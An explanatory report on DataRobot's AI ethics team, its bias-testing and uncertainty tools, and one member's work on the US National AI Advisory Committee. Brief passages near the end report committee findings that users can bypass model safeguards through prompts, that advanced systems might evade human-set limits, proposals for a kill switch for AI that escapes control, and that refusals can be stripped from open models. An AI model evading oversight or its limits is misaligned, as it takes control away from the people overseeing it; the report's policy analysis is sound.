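# DataRobot's AI ethics staff and their part in US AI policy

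## How DataRobot came to employ AI ethicists, 2019 to 2022

DataRobot is a Boston software company that sells tools for building, running and governing machine-learning models. From 2019 it employed a team to work on trust and ethics in AI, and two members of that team later advised the US government. Ted Kwartler, a vice president, joined a federal committee on the use of government data in 2020. In 2022, Haniyeh Mahmoudian, DataRobot's Global AI Ethicist, became one of the first members of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a group of outside experts who advise the President on AI. Both were DataRobot employees at the time, so their names appear in company announcements, in interviews where they spoke for themselves, and on committee reports that many other people also signed.

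Jeremy Achin and Tom de Godoy founded DataRobot in 2012, after leaving data science jobs at the insurer Travelers. Achin explained the product in Xconomy's *DataRobot Downloads $54M Led by NEA to Automate Data Science Tasks*. A user loads a data set and tells the software what to predict. The software draws on hundreds of open-source algorithms, tests hundreds or thousands of candidate solutions against each other, and returns the models with the highest estimated accuracy. Achin wanted business analysts with no training in statistics to be able to use it. Rob May, who ran another machine-learning startup, thought software could probably take over the bottom 20 or 30 percent of a data scientist's work.

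By April 2021, DataRobot's customers included a third of the Fortune 50, along with large banks, health insurers and US defense, intelligence and civilian agencies, according to the company (DataRobot 2021). Investors valued it at $6.3 billion that July, up from $2.7 billion the previous November, according to VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI development platform DataRobot raises $270M, acquires Algorithmia*. These customers mostly bought predictive AI, meaning models trained to estimate one outcome. The company has since moved into generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and into agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. DataRobot's *A 3X Leader for the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a single platform for all three.

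### Predictive models and the buyers' worries

Lending is the textbook use of predictive models. According to FinRegLab, which researches technology in finance, a lender usually sorts loans into good and bad and trains a model to predict which class a new application will fall into. Most lenders have relied on logistic regression or similar techniques. Logistic regression multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The lender may then use the estimated risk to set the interest rate and credit limit.

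Anyone can read the weights in such a formula, but many machine-learning models have no short list of weights because they combine the same facts in thousands of ways. Banks adopted machine learning decades ago to catch fraud but have moved more slowly in credit decisions, for regulatory and technical reasons, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026).

Hospitals often use models to predict readmission, the return of a patient within 30 days of discharge. DataRobot's *Reduce 30-day readmissions rate*, a tutorial for users, cites a US government estimate of 3.3 million readmissions in 2011, at a cost of $41.3 billion. If a model can identify the patients most likely to return, staff can give them more attention before they leave. Phoenix Children's, a hospital system, used DataRobot's software to predict missed appointments. According to DataRobot's *AI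 elevates patient care at Phoenix Children's*, it now identifies about 9,000 appointments a year that patients would otherwise have missed, without a team of data scientists.

At Symphony, a care network that used DataRobot's predictions for up to 80,000 patients a year, some doctors and nurses said they would not let a robot make decisions for them. One nurse insisted the model had wrongly marked a patient as a readmission risk. Nathan Patrick Taylor, who ran the project, asked her to look again at the patient's data, starting from the factors the software had listed as reasons for its prediction, and she found several risk factors. This story comes from Constellation Research's *Nathan Patrick Taylor*, a profile of a satisfied customer, so it is unsurprising that the model turned out to be right. Such explanations are just as useful when the nurse is right, because they show her where the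 model went wrong.

The Financial Brand's *How Banks Can Shed Light on the ‘Black Box’ of AI Decision-Making* reports that banks, too, often struggled to explain why a model had approved or denied a loan application. A "black box" is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose reasoning is not. Unexplained decisions were also a compliance problem, because bank supervisors had issued guidance, SR 11-7, on the harm from "incorrect or misused model outputs". DataRobot's *Automating Model Risk Compliance* presents the company's software as a way to meet that guidance.

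The other worry was bias, because a model that learns from past decisions can learn the unfairness in them and apply it to every new applicant. In June 2019 DataRobot (2019) surveyed more than 350 executives and managers in the US and Britain who helped to decide on AI purchases. Of those surveyed, 42% were very or extremely concerned about bias, and 38% still used systems that showed them little or nothing of how their data fed into the results. They worried most about damage to their brand and loss of customers' trust. More than half (54%) planned to hire staff to manage trust in AI, and 48% planned to bring in outside vendors to oversee it.

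DataRobot collected these figures from the market it sold to, and they are weak evidence of how often models were biased. They are better evidence of what the company thought its buyers would pay for in the year it set up its ethics team.

The field calls the remedy responsible AI, which means designing, building and running AI systems so that they are fair, safe, explainable and accountable. DataRobot preferred the term "Trusted AI" for much the same practice. AI governance is narrower and covers the rules, roles and checks by which an organisation oversees a system from data collection to retirement. US organisations got a common reference for this work in January 2023, when the standards agency NIST issued its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on finding and managing AI risks. DataRobot's team started more than three years earlier, when customers had no agreed standard to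 work from.

### The Trusted AI team

DataRobot formed the Trusted AI team in 2019 under Kwartler. His background was in business analytics. He had an MBA from Notre Dame, had been an analytics executive at the insurer Liberty Mutual and had worked at Amazon, according to Dataversity's *Ted Kwartler*. He also taught at Harvard's Extension School and wrote a textbook on text mining. (Federal documents list him as Edward Kwartler.)

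By August 2020 he led more than 40 software engineers, data scientists and developers, according to a press release from DataRobot (2020). This was a product group, so the number does not show how many people worked specifically on ethics. The group wrote features for the company's platform, including Humble AI, which lets a customer decide what should happen when a model is unsure of its prediction. It also built statistical tools for assessing bias, confidence and robustness, which DataRobot's *AI You Can Trust* names as the team's main work.

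Mahmoudian earned a doctorate in astrophysics from the University of Bonn and worked as a data scientist at ACI Worldwide and then at Oracle, where she concentrated on fairness in machine learning. She joined DataRobot in June 2019, according to The Org's directory entry *Haniyeh Mahmoudian*. There she did research, worked with customers, and wrote some of the code for bias and fairness testing in the product. According to her DataRobot biography, she also started that work.

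In April 2021 DataRobot named Mahmoudian its Global AI Ethicist, a new post, and gave her a new Applied AI Ethics Team to lead. The company wanted the team to produce technical resources and governance frameworks, give customers practical guidance, and supply "thought leadership", which in practice meant articles, talks and interviews. In VentureBeat's *DataRobot exec talks humble AI, regulation*, Kwartler said the "applied" part meant getting clients' senior managers to think about a model's implications for strategy and reputation. They understood these, he said, even if they might not follow the mathematics. The division between this team and the Trusted AI team was loose. Kwartler described applied ethics as the work of a team he helped to lead, and the company's biography of Mahmoudian places her in the Trusted AI team.

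A few colleagues also published under their own names. Sarah Khatry had worked in longform journalism and experimental physics before becoming a data scientist, according to DataRobot's *Author Sarah Khatry*. According to the World Economic Forum's *Sarah Khatry*, she both helped produce content, tools and frameworks for responsible AI and reviewed live AI projects for bias, robustness and security. Tori Orr, an Air Force veteran with experience in science communication, did only public-facing work. The biography in VentureBeat's *Tori Orr, DataRobot* states explicitly that Orr is not a data scientist.

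### First work outside the company

Mahmoudian's early link to government came during the pandemic, when the US government used her research on modelling levels of risk to improve its COVID-19 forecasts, according to VentureBeat's *How to approach AI more responsibly, according to a top AI ethicist* (2021). Eric Hargan, then deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services, called her work "instrumental" in ensuring that the simulation was unbiased. His praise is slightly weaker evidence because it appeared in an article about an award for which Kwartler and others had nominated her. By mid-2021, she had also briefed dozens of congressional offices on algorithmic bias.

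Kwartler himself had a more formal federal role, as a member of the Advisory Committee on Data for Evidence Building. Congress created the committee through the Evidence Act, a 2018 law meant to make government data more useful for judging whether public programs work. The U.S. Department of Commerce called for outside nominees in late 2019 and limited the committee to two years from its first meeting. The law reserved seats for certain types of officials, such as agency chief data officers, and left the appointments to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Most members came from federal and state government, universities and nonprofits. Kwartler was the only one from a software company, judging by the list that the Bureau of Economic Analysis published.

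The committee's task was to advise OMB on how agencies could share and link their data, and open them to researchers, without exposing the people described in them. AI was at most a side issue. DataRobot described his role differently when it announced his appointment in August 2020, saying that he would give "strategic guidance related to the ethical use of federal data".

The Advisory Committee on Data for Evidence Building finished its work in October 2022 with its *Year 2 Report*, which contains 45 recommendations. In the first group, the committee asked OMB to issue the regulations that the Evidence Act required, which were still missing after four years. One of these would establish a presumption that federal statistical agencies may use other agencies' data unless a statute forbids it. The committee also wanted OMB to weigh the risk of disclosure against the usefulness of the data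 when deciding who may see which data, and to identify promising privacy-preserving technologies within one to three years. One such technology is secure multiparty computation, which lets several agencies calculate a joint result without showing each other their records.

Most of the other recommendations concerned a proposed National Secure Data Service, which the federal government would own and a contractor would run. Its staff would include "data concierges" to help researchers find and access data, and its software would track the origin of every data set and every analysis of it. None of the 45 recommendations dealt with AI models.

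Kwartler signed the report as one of 26 members, and it does not distinguish his contribution from the others'. When the committee presented its results at a meeting, two professors, Leonard Burman and Kenneth Troske, spoke for the expert group on privacy, confidentiality and data ethics, the subject closest to his own. A federal commission had already proposed the data service in 2017, and Congress set up a demonstration project for it in the CHIPS and Science Act of July 2022, three months before the final report. Kwartler's seat still shows that officials were willing to treat a vendor's head of Trusted AI as an expert on data ethics two years before Mahmoudian joined NAIAC.

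In May 2021 DataRobot joined a World Economic Forum initiative on the governance of AI and machine learning. Companies and public bodies in the initiative designed and tested policy frameworks together, with projects on protecting children, facial recognition and the design of an AI regulator. DataRobot promised to work closely with the other members and share what it had learned, but made no commitments that an outsider could later check. Khatry wrote for the Forum's website on subjects including the environmental impact of AI.

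### An ethicist on a vendor's payroll

An obvious reason for doubt is that an ethicist paid by a software vendor also helps to sell the software, since a bank that feels reassured about bias is more likely to buy it. DataRobot did little to hide this connection. Announcing Mahmoudian's new post, Kwartler said that remaining scepticism about AI came mostly from concerns about bias and lack of transparency, and that the company had built its reputation on trustworthy systems.

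VentureBeat asked Mahmoudian in 2021 whether AI ethics was turning into a buzzword or a facade. "To be honest, it is used as a buzzword in industry," she replied, but she thought companies had also begun to take it seriously because they feared that bad headlines would lose them customers. Her account of the incentive is fair, and it matches what buyers had told DataRobot in 2019. But when a bank that is DataRobot's customer refuses someone a loan, the bank's fear of bad headlines protects that person only if somebody finds out what happened.

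The company's answer was that ethics has to be built into the tools. Machine-learning systems need "trustworthy and ethical parameters built in from the start", Mahmoudian said on her appointment, and she told VentureBeat that responsible AI belongs in every stage of the work. The argument is strong for DataRobot because the company said its platform built 2.5 million models a day, many of them presumably for people with no statistical training, who would not think to test for bias unless the software prompted them. An employee who can change the product can reach those users in a way that an outside critic cannot. Customers can also run a bias test themselves, so it is easier to check than a statement of principles.

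It does not remove the conflict, though. Mahmoudian took a broad view of ethics, in which even a model that performs badly might count as unethical because it affects the people it is used on. On that view, improving the software also makes it more ethical, so the ethicist and the sales department will seldom disagree. They would disagree if a customer wanted an accurate, well-tested model for a purpose the ethicist thought wrong. Mahmoudian described no such case in the interview, and when DataRobot announced her team, it did not say whether the team could turn a customer away.

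## What the team taught about bias and uncertain predictions, 2020 to 2022

Between 2020 and 2022, DataRobot's Trusted AI team used guides, blog posts and interviews to teach customers how to test a model for bias and what to do when a prediction is uncertain. Much of this teaching came with a matching feature in the company's software. Kwartler and Mahmoudian also began to say publicly what they wanted from regulators.

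### Measuring bias

DataRobot uses "bias" to mean a difference in how a model performs for different groups of people, such as men and women. Anyone with the right data can calculate it. Fairness is harder to determine because it depends on circumstances, values and law, according to *Bias and Fairness as Dimensions of Trusted AI*, a DataRobot guide for customers.

The guide gives training data as the largest source of bias. The data may reflect unfair past decisions or leave out some groups. Wright (2022), in *The unintended consequences of AI done wrong*, recalls a hiring algorithm at Amazon that marked women down because it copied existing hiring practices. In TechNewsWorld's *More Than One in Three Firms Burned by AI Bias*, Matthew Feeney of the Cato Institute, a think tank, gave the example of facial recognition, which is much less reliable on Black people when the training photos include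 too few of them.

The choice of what to predict can also introduce bias. DataRobot's teaching examples on hiring use a model that predicts whether a company will hire a candidate, not whether the candidate would do the job well. Such a model will learn the preferences of past recruiters, good and bad. Lenders have a similar problem with their labels, the recorded outcomes a model learns from. A lender finds out who repays only among the people it lent to, so it has no outcomes for the good applicants it turned away.

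DataRobot's software offers several fairness tests for models that give a yes-or-no answer. Some compare how often each group gets the outcome it wants, which the company calls fairness by representation. Others compare how often the model is right about each group, which it calls fairness by error. According to DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness reference*, fairness by representation suits customers who control the outcome or are willing to depart from the pattern in their data, while fairness by error suits those who want the model to be equally accurate for every group.

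The same model can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply to a lender for loans:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Applicants who would repay | 100 | 70 |
| Approved | 100 | 70 |
| Approved and would repay | 80 | 56 |

The lender approves 50% of the men and 35% of the women, and 35 divided by 50 is 0.70. DataRobot's default threshold is 0.8, so the model fails. The threshold matches the "four-fifths rule" in US government guidelines on hiring. (According to DataRobot, an employer that falls below four-fifths violates the law. That is too strong, because US agencies treat a shortfall as evidence of discrimination, which the employer can still answer. The guidelines also cover hiring and not loans.)

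But among the applicants who would repay, the lender approves 80 of 100 men and 56 of 70 women, which is 80% of each, so the model passes a test of error that DataRobot calls true favorable rate parity. *Evaluating group fairness*, a guide from another software vendor, Dataiku, uses the more common name, equality of opportunity.

A perfectly accurate model would approve exactly the 100 men and 70 women who would repay, but the ratio of approval rates would still be 0.70. The gap exists because a smaller share of the women who applied would repay. Whether the lender should accept that gap depends partly on its cause. If the women are less likely to repay because employers underpay them, a lender can pass the equal-opportunity test and still make lending decisions that reflect the unfair pay.

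### Reducing bias

According to DataRobot's guide, a customer can act on bias in the data before training, during training, or in the predictions afterwards. DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness* describes two methods that the current software automates. Reweighing makes some rows of the training data count for more than others. Rejection option-based classification does not alter the trained model but changes its predictions for people close to the cut-off, where the model is least certain.

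In the lending example, changing answers near the cut-off could mean approving the ten women who just missed it. The lender would then approve 80 women, or 40%, and the ratio would rise to 0.80. If five of the ten would repay, the lender would approve 61 of 70 creditworthy women, or 87%, against 80% of creditworthy men. It would then meet the 0.8 threshold on both tests. But it would also make five more bad loans, and a creditworthy man who just missed the cut-off could fairly object that the lender didn't move it for him. US credit law forbids discrimination by sex, so he might have a legal claim.

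According to DataRobot, mitigating bias typically makes a model slightly less accurate. Mitigation also works on only one protected characteristic at a time, so a customer who has corrected a model for gender cannot then correct it for race. The reweighing method does not work with plain logistic regression, the technique most lenders have relied on.

### Who chooses the measure

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives customers eleven measures of bias. According to its *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics*, no model can satisfy all of them at once, so somebody has to decide which measure counts. AWS advises customers to consult the people with a stake in the decision.

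Mahmoudian gave much the same advice. Her code for DataRobot's software included the statistical parity test, which compares approval rates, and explained the results in ordinary language. She told VentureBeat in July 2021 that informing non-technical people that their model is biased solves nothing unless they also learn where to look. She thought the right measure depended on the use. An employer would probably want equal representation because it wants a diverse workforce, while a hospital would care more that the model did not wrongly deny patients access. On EqualAI's podcast *Dr. Haniyeh Mahmoudian (DataRobot)*, she argued for involving several groups of stakeholders and discussed what to ask before anyone designs a model.

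DataRobot's software includes a questionnaire for customers who are unsure which measure to use. Each question depends on the previous answer, and the software then recommends a measure. DataRobot describes the recommendation as a "guidepost" that may not be right for the case.

Kwartler wanted regulators to choose the fairness measure, at least for some uses. He told VentureBeat that a rule could require statistical parity in hiring, so that every employer worked to a common benchmark. He also wanted more people involved in design choices that companies now leave to the data scientist.

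Kwartler's answer is the strongest for people affected by a model's decisions. A lender that picks its own test can pick one its model already passes, and the stakeholders it consults are unlikely to include applicants it has refused. But a fixed measure will sometimes be unsuitable. An employer whose qualified applicants are split as unevenly between groups as the creditworthy ones in the lending example would fail a parity test even if it judged every candidate correctly.

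### Humble AI

DataRobot launched Humble AI in June 2020. It deals with individual predictions, whereas bias tests look at whole groups. Khatry (2020) explained in *Humility in AI* that even a well-built model has weak spots, and that if the customer can define them mathematically, a person can step in at those points.

The customer writes rules, each with a trigger and an action. According to DataRobot's *Set up humility rules*, one trigger responds to an uncertain prediction, such as a score close to the cut-off, another to a number outside its usual range, and a third to a category not on the customer's list. When a trigger fires, the software can replace the prediction with a value the customer set in advance, return an error, or leave the prediction unchanged and record the event.

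A lender might use a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay, and automatically approve anyone who scores 0.50 or above. If the lender adds a rule that returns an error for scores between 0.45 and 0.55, an applicant at 0.52 no longer gets an automatic decision, while an applicant at 0.90 is still approved. A second rule, for incomes above $400,000, would also catch a $50,000 income that a clerk typed with an extra zero.

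Kwartler told VentureBeat that the middle band is where "a human has to go review it". The software has no action that does this, so a lender that wants a loan officer to look at an applicant who scores 0.52 has to build its own way to send the case to that officer. The two rules that DataRobot recommends to customers only record the event.

Khatry thought some systems should act without waiting for a person's approval. In DataRobot's *The Feedback Loop* (2020), she gave the example of online advertising, where software bids for space in a fraction of a second, too quickly for anyone to review each bid. For such systems, she favoured letting the software run by itself but allowing people to intervene when needed, even on a single prediction.

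Replacing the prediction is the most doubtful of the three actions. DataRobot (2020) suggested that customers might choose a "safe" value, the one that carries the least risk when the model is unsure. For a lender, that is usually a refusal. The lender would then refuse everyone in the uncertain band, and if more women than men scored there, the rule could widen the gap in approval rates. The replacement can also be wrong. In one of DataRobot's examples, predictions are supposed to fall between 1 and 50, the model returns 100, and the software changes it to 55, which is still outside the range, though the company uses the example only to show which rule takes priority.

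Above all, the rules miss confident errors. The uncertainty trigger flags only scores near the cut-off, so it depends on the model's scores being accurate. If 100 applicants score 0.95, about 95 of them should repay. If only 80 do, the model is overconfident, and the trigger catches none of the 20 who default because their scores are all far from the cut-off. Similarly, a model that has learned to score women unfairly low may put them so far below the cut-off that the trigger doesn't flag them. The triggers for unusual data check one fact at a time, so an applicant aged 19 with 30 years in the same job would pass because neither number is unusual by itself.

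Catching such errors requires comparing predictions with what happened afterwards. Kwartler thought most companies did this poorly, and he cited a DataRobot survey of executives in which very few monitored their models once they were in use. Monitoring is harder in lending because a loan may take years to go bad, and the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### How far the methods carry over to generative AI

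The team developed these methods for predictive models. Some of the bias tests still work on a language model if a company uses it like a predictive model. For example, an employer that uses a language model to accept or reject applicants can compare acceptance rates between groups.

When a model writes a letter of reference or answers a medical question, there is no single favourable outcome to count, so testers have to devise their own questions. Dilmegani's *Bias in AI*, updated in October 2026, reports tests of 114 models, including language models. In the multiple-choice part, the correct answer was "cannot be determined". Each question ran twice, with that option last and then first, so that a model's preference for a position in the list would not be mistaken for prejudice. Such a test is useful for comparing models, but answering quiz questions is quite different from dealing with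 a real applicant.

Humility rules work less well for language models, because free text has no cut-off for a prediction to fall near, and a wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one. In Government Transformation's *What does it take to trust AI?*, DataRobot acknowledged that language models are difficult to evaluate and monitor, while offering tools for doing both.

### What they wanted from regulators

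In the June 2021 interview with VentureBeat, Kwartler called the European Union's AI Act, proposed two months earlier, "a very reasoned approach" that balanced prosperity with security. He liked clear definitions of high-risk uses. He was less enthusiastic about a US bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required companies with revenue above $50 million to assess the impact of algorithms that affect people. He found it very broad for a technology that keeps changing.

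His main complaint was ambiguity. He said companies were willing to write impact assessments, accept outside audits and monitor their models, but needed to know what the rules would be. He agreed that a national approach would be better than 50 states each regulating AI, and pointed out that California or Washington could determine the rules for the whole country on its own. Mahmoudian made a similar case a month later. She thought the European proposal would reduce the risk for companies because it specified which uses counted as high-risk and what testing and auditing they would need.

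Both based their arguments mostly on what companies needed, and they did not discuss in either interview what a person could do about an unfair decision. Their employer also stood to gain, because it sold the testing and monitoring tools that such rules would require.

In 2021 DataRobot worked with the World Economic Forum and academics to survey more than 350 technology managers, data scientists and development leads about AI bias. The respondents were in the US and Britain and used AI or planned to. DataRobot (2022), which published the results that January, reported that 81% of technology leaders wanted government regulation of AI bias and that demand for it was growing.

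Respondents agreed only that regulation "would be helpful in defining and preventing AI bias", as BigDATAwire's *Organizations Struggle with AI Bias* (2022) reports. Support had been higher, at 85%, in DataRobot's previous survey, *The State of AI Bias in 2019*. The drop could be due to chance, given the sample sizes, or to the different mix of respondents, since the earlier survey covered only people involved in buying AI. In the 2021 survey, 45% feared that regulation would raise costs and make AI harder to adopt, so at least a quarter of respondents must have both welcomed regulation and worried about these effects.

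Of the organisations surveyed, 36%, or roughly 125, had suffered from bias in their algorithms. Within that group, 62% had lost revenue, 61% had lost customers, 43% had lost employees and 35% had paid legal fees. Only 6%, or seven or eight organisations, reported damage to their brand or a backlash in the media. This counts somewhat against Mahmoudian's view that companies take ethics seriously because they fear bad headlines, since few of them had faced any. The lost customers fit her view better, although a company can't easily tell whether a customer left because of bias or because of price or service.

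DataRobot also found that 77% of organisations had a test for bias in place before they discovered any. The tests may have failed, or they may be how the companies found the bias. According to Wright, two-thirds of respondents called automatic bias detection an important feature in an AI platform, a result that favoured DataRobot because it sold one. The respondents were all technologists reporting on their own organisations, and DataRobot did not survey the people the models were used to assess.

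TechNewsWorld asked two sceptics of new regulation about the survey. Feeney thought AI too broad a subject to regulate, because it covers everything from driverless cars to weapons. Kwartler's proposal partly meets this objection, because a measure required for hiring would apply only to hiring. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, another think tank, said that people sometimes speak of AI bias when they mean discrimination. He thought that if a landlord discriminates, the authorities should enforce existing law, whether or not the landlord used an algorithm. This works well when the discrimination is plain, but it is less help to a lender that has an approval ratio of 0.70 and treats everyone who would repay equally. That lender still would not know whether it had discriminated.

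## Mahmoudian on the National AI Advisory Committee, 2022 to 2026

On 14 April 2022 Mahmoudian became one of the first 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required the Secretary of Commerce to set up the committee after consulting the White House science office, the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of defense, energy and state, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*. NIST provides the committee's staff support.

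The act lists thirteen subjects on which the committee advises the President and the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates federal work on AI. They include American competitiveness, the workforce, legal accountability and progress toward artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do most of what people can. The committee cannot make rules, and agencies are free to ignore its advice. It must report to the President and Congress after its first year and then every three years, according to Axios' *Biden administration takes step forward on AI policy* (2022). Members are volunteers who serve three-year terms, and the Secretary may give them a second term, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

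### The members and their employers

The department chose the members from public nominations. Sorted by employer, the list in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* looks like this:

| Sector | Members | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Credo AI, DataRobot, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Parity, Salesforce, SAS, Workday |
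| Universities | 7 | Brooklyn Law School, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Ohio State, Rice, Stanford, UC San Diego |
| Non-profits | 6 | AIandYou, Benefits Data Trust, Data & Society, EqualAI, Markle Foundation, Special Competitive Studies Project |
| Trade associations | 1 | BSA, which represents software companies |
| Labour | 1 | AFL-CIO, the trade union federation |

Industry held 13 of the 27 seats, counting the trade association. By May 2024 four members had left, two of them from non-profits, leaving industry with a narrow majority of 12 out of 23.

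Such a committee might go easy on its members' employers or recommend things they sell. In its first year, the committee urged government and business to adopt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. That may well have been good advice, but it also suited DataRobot, which sold tools for the testing and monitoring recommended in the framework.

Civil-rights groups had tried to influence the committee's membership before anyone was appointed. In the ACLU's *NAIAC Coalition Letter* (2021), eight organisations asked the government to include civil-rights and civil-liberties perspectives. Janet Haven, the director of one of the eight, Data & Society, was appointed to the committee. Five of the others spoke to it in June 2023, during a week of briefings that also included disability advocates and trade unions. The committee published their concerns in *Exploring the Impact of AI* (2023). Speakers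 could not vote, however, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO was the only member from a labour organisation.

The other safeguard was openness. The committee met in public, and anyone could send written comments, though few people did. NIST's *NAIAC Public Comments* covers the first ten meetings. It lists no written comments for three of them and one comment, from a NIST employee, for the July 2023 meeting.

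On 22 February 2024 the committee voted on four documents about AI in law enforcement, according to NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024). Federal agencies publish inventories of the AI they use, but could leave out common commercial products and sensitive police uses. Two of the documents recommended narrowing those exceptions. Ashley Llorens of Microsoft sat out the vote on commercial products, and the minutes don't record why. Mahmoudian voted "approve with edits" on all four, but this reveals little about her own views, because most of the members present did the same and nobody voted against any of the documents.

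### The AI Futures group

The same minutes list Mahmoudian as co-chair of AI Futures, a working group on the opportunities and risks of future AI. Her co-chair was Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists the other members as of April 2024 as Llorens, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services and the philosopher David Danks. Four of the six, including Mahmoudian, worked for AI companies. A separate group dealt with safety, trust and rights, subjects closer to her work on bias at DataRobot.

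AI Futures invited experts to speak in public and wrote up what they said. Its first findings came from a hearing on 3 August 2023 with three speakers. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, works on how people can keep control of AI. Francesca Rossi worked on AI ethics at IBM, which also had a member on the committee. Four more experts spoke about open models at the same meeting, which the committee had scheduled for two hours, so each of the seven must have had little time to speak.

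The group published its account that October as NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023). It contains four findings.

The group's first point is that harm can come from malicious use, unintended effects, or failed safety measures. A criminal may use a language model to write scam emails. A system built to win clicks may unintentionally polarise its users. Users can bypass a model's safeguards through their prompts, and the group thought that more sophisticated systems might find ways to bypass limits set by people on their own.

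The second finding concerns jobs and society. The group noted that studies of AI and employment measure how many tasks AI could affect, not how many people will lose their jobs. It still thought inequality could rise sharply, even as productivity grew, unless the government watched the labour market and prepared policies such as wage insurance. It also listed privacy, copyright and faked content as concerns.

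The third finding is that some risks could be catastrophic, including AI that its developers cannot predict, attacks on elections, and help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. The group said that many of these are extreme versions of the risks in the first two findings, and that experts disagreed about whether superhuman AI was feasible and how likely such disasters were.

The fourth finding is a list of remedies "suggested by the experts". Governments could attach risk to the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. They could also turn some of the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had given the White House in July 2023 into binding ones, and require outside verification, registration or licensing of certain systems. The experts also suggested a "kill switch" for AI that escapes control, safety standards that products for high-risk uses must meet before launch, and two research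 programmes, one public and one classified.

These suggestions would place obligations on different parties. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. If the law regulates AI according to the risk of each use, the bank has to show that its lending is fair, and the model's developer may have no obligations. If the law requires a licence for the model, the developer needs permission before any bank can use it. A government could do both, but it would have to decide how much to require of each party. The group left that choice open in its findings and mostly did not identify who made which suggestion. NIST classes the document as "non-decisional", so it was not formal advice to the President. The group itself asked for little beyond wider use of risk frameworks such as NIST's, honesty with users about when they are dealing with an AI, and more research on how to explain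 and validate models.

The document names the working group but no individual contributors, so it is impossible to tell how much of it Mahmoudian wrote.

### Later work on science

The record is clearer for two May 2024 documents, each of which lists Mahmoudian among six contributors. They followed hearings in September 2023 and in February and April 2024. The February hearing had speakers from Google, Microsoft, NASA and two universities. According to the minutes, Mahmoudian thanked the panel and opened the questions. Members asked how AI might help the social sciences and what it would change in graduate education.

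NAIAC's *Harnessing AI for Scientific Progress* (2024) recommends steady funding for AI in science, including training for scientists at every career stage. It also recommends an official assessment of the models, data and equipment that each branch of science needs, since these may be quite different for biology and astrophysics.

The companion document, NAIAC's *Enhancing AI’s Positive Impact on Science and Medicine* (2024), contains only findings. One is that people should judge an AI system together with the institution that uses it. A hospital, for example, should ask what a model's training data contain, who gathered them and why. The group also found that AI companies were publishing less of their research and had far more computing power than public universities. It wanted more public investment in open research and computing. Some of that money would probably go to cloud providers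 such as Amazon and Microsoft, whose employees were members of the group, but the case for helping universities does not depend on who supplies the computing.

In February 2024, AI Futures also planned to publish findings and recommendations on AI and the economy within six months, and to study how AI hardware would develop. Neither subject appears in NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), which lists everything the committee had published by January 2025.

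Mahmoudian is not among the six contributors to NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024), which deals with bias, testing and the people around a model. The group on safety, trust and rights produced it, and a quorum of the committee approved it, as it did the science documents.

### Models behind the frontier

In October 2023 the committee also published *Generative AI Away from the Frontier*, which lists no working group or contributors. DataRobot later published an article about it. The document addresses a gap in the companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023, which covered only models more powerful than the best then available. The commitments left out older and smaller models, although far more people had access to them.

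The committee saw three risks in such models. People could use them to obtain dangerous information, such as how to make a chemical weapon, or to extract private information, such as a home address or a trade secret. The models could also produce harmful content very quickly, either because someone wanted disinformation or because the model generated false information by mistake. The committee stressed that nobody outside a few companies knew how large these risks were.

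It recommended that, for models a company keeps under its control, the government encourage companies to extend their commitments to off-frontier models, especially on independent testing and on sharing what they learn about risks. Companies often had this knowledge already but kept it to themselves. For models that anyone can download, it recommended that NIST work with universities, civil society and industry to develop test environments, measurements and tools.

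Open models need separate treatment because anyone can alter them. Suppose NIST tests an open model and finds that it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. Someone can then download the model, remove the refusals and publish the result. NIST's finding doesn't apply to the altered copy, and there may be thousands of copies. The committee therefore wanted a method that testers could apply with little effort to many versions of the same model, and it acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build one.

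Testers were also scarce. AI companies had the most experience attacking generative models to find weaknesses, but legal and technical obstacles could keep them from testing open models. Universities and civil-society groups could test those models more freely but often lacked the experience.

The diagnosis is persuasive, and it matters more as frontier models improve, because the models just behind them improve too. The remedies are weaker, because a company that declined to extend its commitments would face no penalty, and better tests of open models would not give anyone the power to recall a dangerous one. The committee saw benefits in open models, particularly for small companies that cannot afford to build their own, and did not propose restricting them. It wanted to know how large the risks were before the government decided where to regulate.

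### The statement on existential risk

That same month the committee issued *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), a two-sentence statement. The committee wrote that arguments about existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival, "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out discussion of AI's benefits. It did not say whether it thought the risk was real.

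The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, had very different priorities. Its director, Larsen (2023), wrote to the committee on 18 October, the day before its only meeting that month, so the letter was probably not a reply to the statement. Larsen saw a significant chance that AI would seriously threaten national security within three to ten years. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and AI was beginning to automate parts of AI research. Larsen argued that these trends could reinforce each other and produce huge advances within months.

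If that is right, a government that waits for the harm to appear will be too late. Larsen therefore wanted a federal office to license frontier models before companies developed or released them, with the power to pause a project in an emergency. He also wanted a register of advanced AI chips, since nobody can build such models without them. He thought voluntary standards would not be enough because companies profit from pressing ahead even when the risks are severe.

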